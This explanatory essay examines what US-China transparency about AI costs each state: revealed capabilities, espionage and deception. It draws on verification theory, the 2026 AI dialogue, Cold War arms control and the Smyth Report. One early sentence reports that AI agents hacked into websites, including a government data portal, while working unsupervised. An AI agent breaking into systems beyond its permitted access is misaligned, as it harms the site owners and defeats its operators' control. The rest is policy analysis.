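# The strategic costs of AI transparency between states: revealed capabilities, espionage and deception

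## What do states disclose about AI, and what can it cost them?

Transparency between states about artificial intelligence (AI) means that governments, and the companies on their territory, let other governments learn what AI systems they have, how they built them and what has gone wrong with them. It matters most between the United States and China, which are the two leading AI powers and nuclear-armed rivals. People who fear an AI race or an accidental war usually ask for more transparency. Governments hesitate, partly for good reasons, because the evidence that would reassure a rival often helps that rival too.

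A *transparency measure* is any arrangement by which a state or its companies let others learn about their AI work. Examples include giving a foreign ministry a list of large computing sites, publishing a test result, warning of an accident and admitting inspectors. A *confidence-building measure*, or CBM, is narrower: a voluntary, usually non-binding step by which rivals exchange information or contact to lower the risk of miscalculation. *Verification* means checking whether a state's statement is true or its promise kept. If a government declares that it owns 200,000 AI chips, outsiders could verify this by counting them. The literature doesn't always separate CBMs from verification. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists monitoring among the usual tools of CBMs.

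Confidence-building measures (CBMs) date from the Cold War, and an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence journal, recounts their history. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading events. In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement on incidents at sea between their navies. In 2013 they extended their crisis links to cyber incidents, and on 31 October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. But states can stop complying with CBMs. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information on its armed forces required by the Vienna Document, a European CBM agreement.

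### What there is to disclose

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train one on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's *training compute*, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training produces a very large file of numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone who copies that file has the model. When developers release a model, they often publish a *system card*, which describes its tested capabilities, risks and safeguards.

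Some of these quantities reveal others. Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 chips, each able to do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site can do at most about 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a real training run would get only part of that. Intentionally or not, the state has told its rival the most compute it could use to train a model there by a given date.

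Disclosures differ in content, and a rival can do different things with each.

| What the disclosure concerns | Usual form | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | Product launch, test score, official statement | Learn that the thing is possible, and compare it with its own models |
| How developers achieved it | Research paper, released code or weights | Copy the method |
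| How many chips a state has | Declaration, company accounts, filing with a regulator | Estimate the largest model the state can train |
| Where the computing sites are | Site list, planning documents | Watch, infiltrate or attack them |
| What safeguards exist | System card, safety policy, description of tests | Adopt them, or look for the gaps |
| What went wrong | Incident report, message over a direct line | Rule out an attack, or find a weakness |

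Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. Companies write system cards for customers and the public, but analysts in a rival's ministries read them too, without giving anything in return. A report to a domestic regulator can include more detail because the law can require the regulator to keep it confidential, though the detail can still leak from the regulator. A message to a rival government can stay private and form part of a bargain in which each side gives something, but it delivers the information directly to the reader most able to use it.

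Information disclosed to one of these audiences soon reaches the others. In 2026 the American developer OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. This public admission also gave Beijing information about what American systems could do unsupervised, without any agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

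### Why anyone wants disclosure

The case for disclosure rests on the danger of governments misjudging each other. Leaders judge a rival by its capabilities and its intentions. They can photograph tanks and count missiles, but the CNAS paper argued that forces will become harder to compare as military strength moves into software, and that a government that misjudges relative strength is more likely to enter a conflict by mistake. The paper allowed that AI might instead improve intelligence so much that states see each other more clearly than before. Five years later, nobody has settled which effect is larger.

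Ignorance about a rival's AI can also reduce safety. A military that believes its rival is rushing an untested system into service will feel pressure to shorten its own tests. The rival sees or suspects this and does the same. CNAS called the result a "race to the bottom" on safety, and a mistaken belief is enough to start it. Disclosing information about testing could help if the rival believes it and the truth is better than the rival had feared. If the rival's fears were accurate, disclosure confirms them.

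According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, because of an intelligence report that an AI system had got wrong. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), retells the CNN report behind the story. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party had assembled when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. The episode fits the argument only in part. If the account is right, the error arose inside the American system and an American caught it, so no Chinese declaration about AI would have prevented it, though a quick way to ask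 Beijing about the ship might have helped.

### Three costs

Disclosure harms a state most directly by revealing its capabilities. It can show a rival how the two compare, and it can give the rival technical knowledge. If the disclosing state is far ahead, its rival may be alarmed into spending more or acting sooner. If it is behind, others learn how hard they can press it. The technical knowledge can be as slight as learning that a method works, which saves others from trying ones that don't, or as complete as a full set of model weights. A government can stop sending reports, as Russia did, but it cannot take back what the other side has already learned.

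Transparency makes espionage easier. Inspectors who come to count chips may also notice how engineers have connected them, who works there and how the guards behave. Even without inspectors, an intelligence service can use a list of sites to decide where to look. AI makes this worse in one respect, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while a spy who photographs a missile has only information about it. Intelligence services spy with or without transparency measures, so a measure should be blamed only for the access it adds to what they already have.

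Deception mainly harms the state that receives the disclosure. A state can declare fewer chips than it owns, exaggerate a capability to deter an attack, or use an emergency line to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident with a runaway program. It can also mislead by disclosing only selected facts, with less risk of being caught. A government that believes a false declaration can be worse off than one that received nothing, because it may relax its own intelligence effort or give up something in exchange.

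### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

So far, governments have chosen the disclosures that give away the least. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, met in New York in September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade-talks mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent said the American aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two largest AI powers.

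On 26 September, the two governments announced two outcomes of the visit, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The first was a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The second was an *incident channel*, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and claimed that the leaders had agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry still used "AI".

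A more serious gap in the wording was that neither government defined an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor, Stephen Wu, asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, previewed the November round in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two sides still had to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how fast and with what information, and what happens if it fails to report them. People close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September and that they planned to take up specifics in November.

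Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He also confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel. Compared with the table above, this agenda covers safeguards and accidents but leaves out chip numbers, site locations and training methods. Those omissions limit the strategic harm from disclosure, but they also mean that neither side would learn much about the other's strength, which is what it fears most. A week after the speech, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds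 Remain Unclear* (2026) that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough (Bloomberg in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be a good thing. Asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

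The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had called in more general terms for AI to remain under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a commitment about military operations.

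The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the November exchange for the 27th. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether they had met that day and, if so, what either side had shared. The lack of confirmation proves little, because the Commerce Ministry gave only a single sentence to the September round, which took place inside trade talks.

The US and Chinese militaries already run confidence-building measures (CBMs) unrelated to AI, including a set of rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The AI dialogue has no such rules to review yet. Officers from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In Shanghai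 they reviewed a year's compliance with the rules on encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

None of these AI arrangements includes verification. The published terms give neither government the right to inspect the other's computing sites, test its models or examine its records after an incident. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military decisions, as TechRadar observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government that received a warning over the incident channel would have to rely on the message and whatever its own intelligence services knew, with no agreed right to ask for proof.

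## Why does evidence that reassures a rival also help it?

Rivals rarely let each other inspect their weapons, and the AI arrangements of 2026 follow that pattern. This is because the access a state needs to check a rival's compliance also reveals things it can exploit, a problem arms control scholars call the *transparency-security tradeoff*. For example, inspectors who come to count chips may also see how the site is guarded.

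Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a theory on this problem. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, though two rivals who held back equally would keep the same balance of power for less money. Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete. If states let inspectors go everywhere, the inspectors would catch cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other. They therefore ask why states refuse such inspections.

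### The two requirements

The model has two states, a *verifier* that checks and a *prover* whose conduct it checks. The verifier wants the prover to stay unarmed and offers concessions in return. In each period the prover decides whether to arm in secret and whether to let the verifier in. Arming costs money and may take several attempts, so the verifier has a chance to notice before the prover has finished. If the prover doesn't let the verifier in, the verifier has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Letting it in raises the chance of detection.

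A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, meaning that the chance of detecting secret arming must be high enough to deter it. The faster a state can arm, and the more the new weapons would change the balance, the higher that chance must be. A ban on nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none.

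Verification also has to meet a security requirement. What the verifier learns must not improve its prospects in a war or an arms race so much that it would rather break the deal and use the knowledge. The verifier may promise never to do this, but the prover knows that nothing enforces the promise.

When the verifier's own spies and satellites are good enough, the two states can sign a deal without inspections. Otherwise they need inspections, and a deal is possible only if these reveal few of the prover's secrets. If inspections reveal many, any access that would satisfy the verifier endangers the prover, and the two states go on arming although both would prefer not to.

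Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections leaked nothing, a deal would always be possible, even where secret arming could quickly produce a decisive weapon. The verifier would see the arming begin and could respond just as it would have done without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. The proof assumes that enough access makes detection certain. That is reasonable for a missile factory but doubtful for AI, because a copy of a model's weights fits on a few storage drives that inspectors might never find.

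### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the prover gains 10 units by breaking the deal undetected and loses 30 if the verifier catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* to the prover. This falls to zero at *p* = 0.25, so the chance of detection must be at least 25% to remove the incentive to cheat.

Now suppose that each percentage point of detection gained through inspections also gives the verifier 0.2 units of advantage, because its inspectors learn about the prover's other forces. At 25% detection, the verifier has 5 units of advantage, which it could exploit by breaking the deal. The deal must therefore save more than 5 units in arms spending and risk of war. If it saves 8, the prover can safely allow detection of up to 40%, so any level between 25% and 40% will work. If it saves only 4, the prover is safe only below 20%,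 which is less than the 25% the verifier needs.

| Change to the example | Detection needed | Part that inspections must supply | Advantage to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25 points | 5 |
| Cheating gains 30 instead of 10 | 50% | 50 points | 10 |
| The verifier's satellites already detect 15% of cheating | 25% | 10 points | 2 |
| Each point of detection leaks a quarter as much | 25% | 25 points | 1.25 |

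In practice, leakage wouldn't rise in a straight line. A state reveals targets as soon as it hands over a list of secret sites, before any inspection, while a tenth visit to the same hall may reveal almost nothing new.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three settings, and it fits them unevenly.

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits, nearly always to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly placed people in the inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam's officials discuss whether granting an inspection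 request would endanger the regime. This evidence supports the theory's account of why Iraq obstructed inspections.

The American side fits the model less well. The model assumes that each state knows what the other stands to lose, and that the verifier may miss cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. But senior American officials mostly didn't notice Saddam's fear. They took his obstruction as proof of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded over weapons that didn't exist. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff there would have been no war. That assumes Washington would have settled for disarmament, but by their own account it was also working to overthrow the regime.

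The interwar evidence is the strongest, because the same governments in the same years treated different weapons differently. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without providing for inspections, which were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, because car and aircraft factories could switch quickly to military production. Such inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to accept them itself. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know.

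Britain's fear differed from the one in the model, though. It worried that inspections would show France that Britain's promise to defend it against a German attack was worth little. An inspection can therefore do harm by showing weakness to a friend. The theory also does little to explain why the naval treaties collapsed in the 1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both to abandon them.

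Officials recognised the problem early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but put more American secrets at risk. It described what inspectors would pick up on the side as "collateral" information. *Collateral information* here means whatever a verifier learns beyond the one fact it came to check.

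Coe and Vaynman's comparisons of particular negotiations are less clear-cut. The superpowers failed to agree a freeze on missile numbers in 1964, but in 1972 they signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which by then could count silos without permission, and note that negotiators limited launchers because satellites could see those but not the missiles. But they concede in the article's online appendix that the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the freeze, which would have locked it into having fewer weapons. They also report there that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted at home, confident that Moscow would refuse. A state's bargaining position is therefore a poor guide to how much access it thought safe.

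The tradeoff eased during negotiations over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF). In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, Washington demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided that it could not accept them itself. In the second round it proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. This fits the theory, but Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the tradeoff was by what the negotiators thought, and leaders who want a treaty for other reasons have a motive to play down its risks.

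The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The tradeoff was present in all three, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending it caused.

### Where an AI computing site falls

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 kinds of armament to see how the technology itself affects the severity of the tradeoff. Their first variable, *distinguishability*, is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much access a verifier needs. The second, *integration*, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much each visit reveals. In the invented example, low distinguishability means that inspections must supply more of the 25 points, and high integration raises the 0.2.

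| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few barriers to a deal | Warships, aircraft: deals rely on each side's own intelligence or on tightly limited access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone".

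A large AI computing site is fairly easy to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers using open sources can detect sites with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

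But distinguishability, in Vaynman and Volpe's sense, concerns what a state uses the site for. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a model that picks targets, and operators can switch between the two by loading different software. From the air, both look like a warehouse with a large power supply, so distinguishability is low. Integration is high, since one site may serve commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, considers what a monitor might need to confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. The monitor might ask for the chip inventory, how the chips are connected, how busy they are, the network traffic and details of the run. From these it could also learn how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks lie and which sites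 do national-security work.

That would put the site in the dead zone. This is an inference, because Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data. They say that most of the technologies they excluded would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits any of them. They attribute the lack of agreements partly to states having little to gain from restraint. Governments that fear an AI race may have more to gain, so the lack of treaties on microprocessors is weak evidence about whether they could agree to limits.

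AI's place in the table also depends on what an agreement covers. If a rule limits only the number or location of a country's large sites, inspectors need to check only whether a site exists. That moves AI to the top right-hand corner, beside warships, where deals are difficult but have happened. SALT I took the same approach by counting silos. Unlike a limit on silos, though, a limit on sites would weaken over time, because the same amount of computing power produces more capable models as training methods improve. AI research also needs relatively few chips, so some of it could take place at sites too small to notice.

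New monitoring tools can make agreements between rivals easier or harder to reach. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, proposed three factors for judging them. The first is whether a tool improves unilateral monitoring, which needs no permission. Small satellites do, and she expects them to make agreements more likely. The second is *demonstrable control*, the verifier's ability to limit what it collects and to prove to the state being inspected that it has done so. The host of a human inspector can choose the route and length of the visit but can't stop the inspector from looking around, whereas a fixed camera records only what the two sides agreed on. The third is concealment. A tool that helps a state hide violations makes agreements harder, while one that helps it shield unrelated secrets makes them easier, and many tools do both.

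Vaynman expected that using AI for monitoring would, on balance, make agreements less likely. AI helps by speeding up the analysis of satellite images. But the state being monitored can't know what a rival might deduce from harmless-looking records with its software, and the monitoring state can't show how its software works without exposing its methods.

### Three inspections or seven

Even a small disagreement over access can matter, as the 1963 nuclear test ban talks show. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban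 underground tests.

Soviet diplomats had long argued that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. A secret American paper from 1963 judged that access to Soviet territory might indeed reveal targets for a strike on Soviet forces.

Whether three or seven visits a year are enough depends on how much secret testing a government is willing to tolerate, which seismologists cannot decide for it. Suppose, in another invented example, that there are fifty ambiguous tremors a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit to a real test site always finds proof. If one of the fifty is a secret test, three visits have a 6% chance of catching it and seven have a 14% chance. If five are tests, the chance of catching at least one is 28% with three visits and 55% with seven. By the 25% standard of the earlier example, three visits would be enough to deter a programme of five tests,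 but even seven would not deter a single test.

Daley draws this lesson from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that the Soviets might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

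Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic disputes over how much checking is enough matter only because checking gives away secrets. If visits revealed nothing, Moscow could have granted as many as the most suspicious American senator wanted. This is persuasive as far as secrets go, but the 1963 paper also recorded a Soviet objection to having any outside authority on Soviet soil whose purpose was to restrain the government. That objection would have applied even to visits that revealed nothing.

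### Daley's loop

Daley argues that in AI these difficulties reinforce one another. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computing power. Each government fears what the other could infer from its records, so it hands over less, which leaves the other less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and revives the original fear. AI speeds up the process, because software that can spot a hidden training run can also reconstruct a laboratory's schedule from routine data. Records handed over today could also reveal more once better software arrives.

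Each link is plausible, but Daley doesn't show a case in which they formed a loop, with each refusal leading to a larger demand. For the test ban, he gives only the two sides' positions in early 1963, when they differed by four visits.

The Cold War cases suggest that the links in this loop can fail. Under SALT I, satellites supplied the evidence without access, so Moscow had nothing to withhold. In the INF talks, the sensor reduced what each inspection revealed. American officials accepted the new plan although they knew the Soviets could hide some violations under it. They lowered both their demands for access and their standard of proof, which is the reverse of what the loop predicts.

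Better analysis doesn't have to make things worse. In the first example, the verifier needed 25 points of detection from inspections and gained 5 units. Suppose AI lets it detect 15% of cheating from outside, so that inspections need to supply only 10 points, but also makes each of those points two and a half times as revealing. The verifier again gains 5 units. Better software shrinks the room for a deal only if it increases the leakage per point by a larger factor than it reduces the points needed from inspections. Nobody knows whether AI will do that. Daley cites an attempt to measure leakage, but it covered six narrow verification tasks rather than an agreement between hostile states.

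Daley proposes two remedies. The first is *filterability*, which means using monitoring channels that pass on little besides the compliance result and let the prover check what they collected and kept. Cryptography has not been proven to achieve this against a state's intelligence services. The second is to have experts from both sides test possible evasions before negotiating positions harden, so that opponents can't raise a new technical objection whenever a deal comes close. Scientists did such work for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He expects these steps to slow the loop without breaking it. The second is also limited because a panel can determine how large a hidden training run the monitors would catch, but legislators can still call that threshold too high.

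Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party carry out the inspections and report only whether the state has complied. Both governments would have to trust that the third party was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it, which would be difficult after the inspections in Iraq.

The most dependable way to weaken the loop may be an agreement that demands less. Daley's imagined agreement provides warning without capping capability, so a state gains less by evading it. If cheating in the first example gained 3 units instead of 10, detection would need to reach only about 9%, and inspections that supplied all of that detection would give the verifier 1.8 units. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reached a similar view from past treaties, in which more dangerous weapons were subject to stricter checking only some of the time. For AI, it judged adding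 further compliance mechanisms more feasible than making inspections more intrusive. A warning agreement also achieves less, because a government learns only that its rival has begun a large training run and must decide for itself what to do. Daley concedes that a state that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to reveal even that much.

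## What can a rival learn from an AI disclosure that it did not already know?

A rival already knows much of what an AI disclosure contains, or would soon find it out. It has its own spies, satellites and engineers, and can buy access to the AI system if it is on sale.

A disclosure may reveal an *achievement* (that something is possible, or how far a project has got) or a *technique* (how the engineers did it). Governments tend to guard techniques and announce achievements, but knowing about an achievement can be more useful to a rival.

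Suppose, in an invented example, that a laboratory could try ten methods, at most one of which works. Each attempt costs one unit, and success is worth 20 units. The laboratory sees a 30% chance that one of the ten works, so a given attempt has a 3% chance of success and returns 0.6 units on average. It doesn't start. Then a rival announces success without saying which method it used. The laboratory now knows that one of the ten works, will find it after 5.5 attempts on average, and can expect a profit of 14.5 units. If the rival had also named the method, the profit would have been 19 units. The announcement alone was therefore worth 14.5 units to the laboratory, and naming the method would have added only 4.5. A laboratory that was already sure one of the methods worked would have gained nothing from the announcement alone.

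### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States published a book-length account of how it had made the atomic bomb. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, explained that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed, and that he was writing for the engineers and scientists who could inform them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had another motive, which was to draw a clear line between what his former employees could and couldn't discuss.

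The censors' rules for drawing that line were an early attempt to measure what a rival would learn. They could pass a fact if competent scientists could deduce it from what was already known "combined with the knowledge that the project was in the overall successful", or if fifteen scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. Under these rules, they passed the nuclear physics and a general account of which ways of making bomb material had worked. Groves kept out the design of the bomb, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry.

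Soviet publishers had a Russian translation of the report in type by mid-November and printed about 30,000 copies. The Soviet project used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers it was recruiting. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Michael Gordin's book about the first Soviet bomb, explains that the report taught Soviet scientists the scope and general direction that a successful programme needed. The physicist Leo Szilard had complained that it showed "the road along which any other nations will have to travel".

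Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, spies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb. Schweber and Wellerstein judge that the most valuable thing they passed on was that a plutonium bomb built on the simple "gun" principle, which fires one piece of material into another, would fizzle. AI laboratories also learn a great deal from failed training runs, and they publish very little about them.

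It is hard to say how much time the Smyth Report saved Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the report, while Groves had at times predicted that it would need 20. But the Soviet Union also had first-rate physicists, German specialists and documents from spies. Barton Bernstein, in the same symposium, thinks the report's contribution is still unclear because so much of the Soviet story remains secret. The physicist Frank von Hippel has written that countries seeking the bomb found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which bomb project scientists helped to found, American scientists had always expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb in due course once its existence was known, with or without espionage, which would make the bombing of Hiroshima a larger disclosure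 than the report.

A rival can also learn from what a state withholds. During the war, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov published a paper in an American journal, whose editors printed it because they feared a refusal would reveal that they were hiding something. Flerov noticed that no American responded to the paper, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, caused by the by-products of fission, had nearly stopped the reactors that made plutonium. Groves had that sentence removed from the next edition, but it appeared word for word in the Russian one. An American physicist who compared the texts in 1948 took this as a sign that the translators had studied both editions closely. If so, the deletion drew their attention to the problem. The evidence isn't conclusive, since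 the British edition reportedly kept the sentence too.

If a state that regularly declared its AI training runs stopped doing so, rivals would have reason to infer that it was hiding one, much as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred in 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb because they had stopped publishing on fission. A government may not notice this drawback of starting to disclose until it wants to keep a project quiet.

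### What each document adds

Developers and governments disclose information about AI in a few standard documents, which differ in how much of their content a rival could learn from other sources.

| Document | What it can add | What a rival could learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Results on dangerous tasks, sometimes for a version without safeguards, and the developer's view of which tests matter | Much of it, by testing the released model |
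| Benchmark score | How far a project has got, as a number comparable with the rival's own | The same number, if the model is on sale |
| Safety paper | A method, which may also improve performance | The method, by independent work or by hiring someone who knows it |
| Incident report | What a system did outside its developer's control, and which barrier failed | Part of it, from victims and the press |
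| Compute declaration | The size of a run and of the computing site behind it | An estimate, from satellite images, chip sales and power use |

The first two rows mostly concern achievements. Once a developer has released a model, a foreign ministry can run the same tests on it, so a published score saves a few days' work. Before release, the score may be the only evidence available. A system card required by domestic law therefore reveals the most if the developer must publish it before release.

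A rival can learn techniques for improving its own models from safety papers, the documents people most often assume to be harmless. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers count it as a safety method because it makes models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but it also makes them perform better. Sharing such work can improve every laboratory's models, or it can help a laboratory that is behind more than one that is ahead.

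Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon requires questions that only specialists can answer, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation on such tests could leak sensitive national security information. A rival that saw the questions would learn which steps the specialists consider hard. A system card that reports only whether a model passed or failed reveals much less.

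Some techniques are safe to hand over to a rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think this happened because both sides gained if neither had an accident, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without describing the weapon. They think research on verification methods and on shared protocols offers the best prospects for cooperation between rivals.

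### From a total and two dates to a count of chips

A compute declaration looks like a dull technical figure, yet a rival can work backwards from it. If a run used *C* operations over *t* seconds, on chips that can each do *r* operations a second and that achieved a share *u* of that maximum, then the number of chips is

*N* = *C* / (*t* × *r* × *u*).

Suppose a government declares a run of 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that lasted 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. The site then averaged about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> a second, so the run would have needed about 35,000 of them working at full speed. Real chips run well below full speed because they wait for data and for one another. The site would have had about 100,000 chips if they averaged 35% of full speed, or about 70,000 if they averaged 50%.

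If the government had declared only the total computation, the run could have lasted a month on 300,000 chips or a year on about 24,000, assuming 35% use in both cases. Adding the start and end dates narrows the range to between 70,000 and 100,000 chips, and the remaining uncertainty is only about efficiency.

The calculation gives the number of chips used in one run. This is only a minimum for the whole country, because other chips may have been serving customers or in military use at the same time. The minimum rises if the country declares other runs that overlap in time, since these normally need separate chips.

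As an earlier section noted, researchers using open sources can find sites a tenth of this size, so an intelligence agency would very likely already know about a site with 100,000 chips. Records of chip purchases and the site's power supply would give it a rough count. If the rival had already reached the figure of 100,000 that way, the declaration would still reveal that the engineers had kept the chips 35% busy for three months. The rival would learn how good the other side is at running large computing sites, which is closer to technique than to achievement and which satellites cannot detect.

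A rival would learn more from repeated reports. Daley points out that data on chip availability and outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also combine even a narrow report with satellite images, power consumption, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements to reconstruct a laboratory's schedule. Each of these sources is weak alone. Job advertisements show what skills a laboratory lacks, and papers show what it worked on perhaps a year ago. An official declaration gives the rival a reliable reference point for correcting its other estimates.

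### How quickly rivals catch up

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, provide the clearest recent test of how much an announced achievement helps a rival. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It published test scores and disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It withheld the details and showed users only a summary of the model's working, partly for competitive reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the full version of o1 on mathematics tests.

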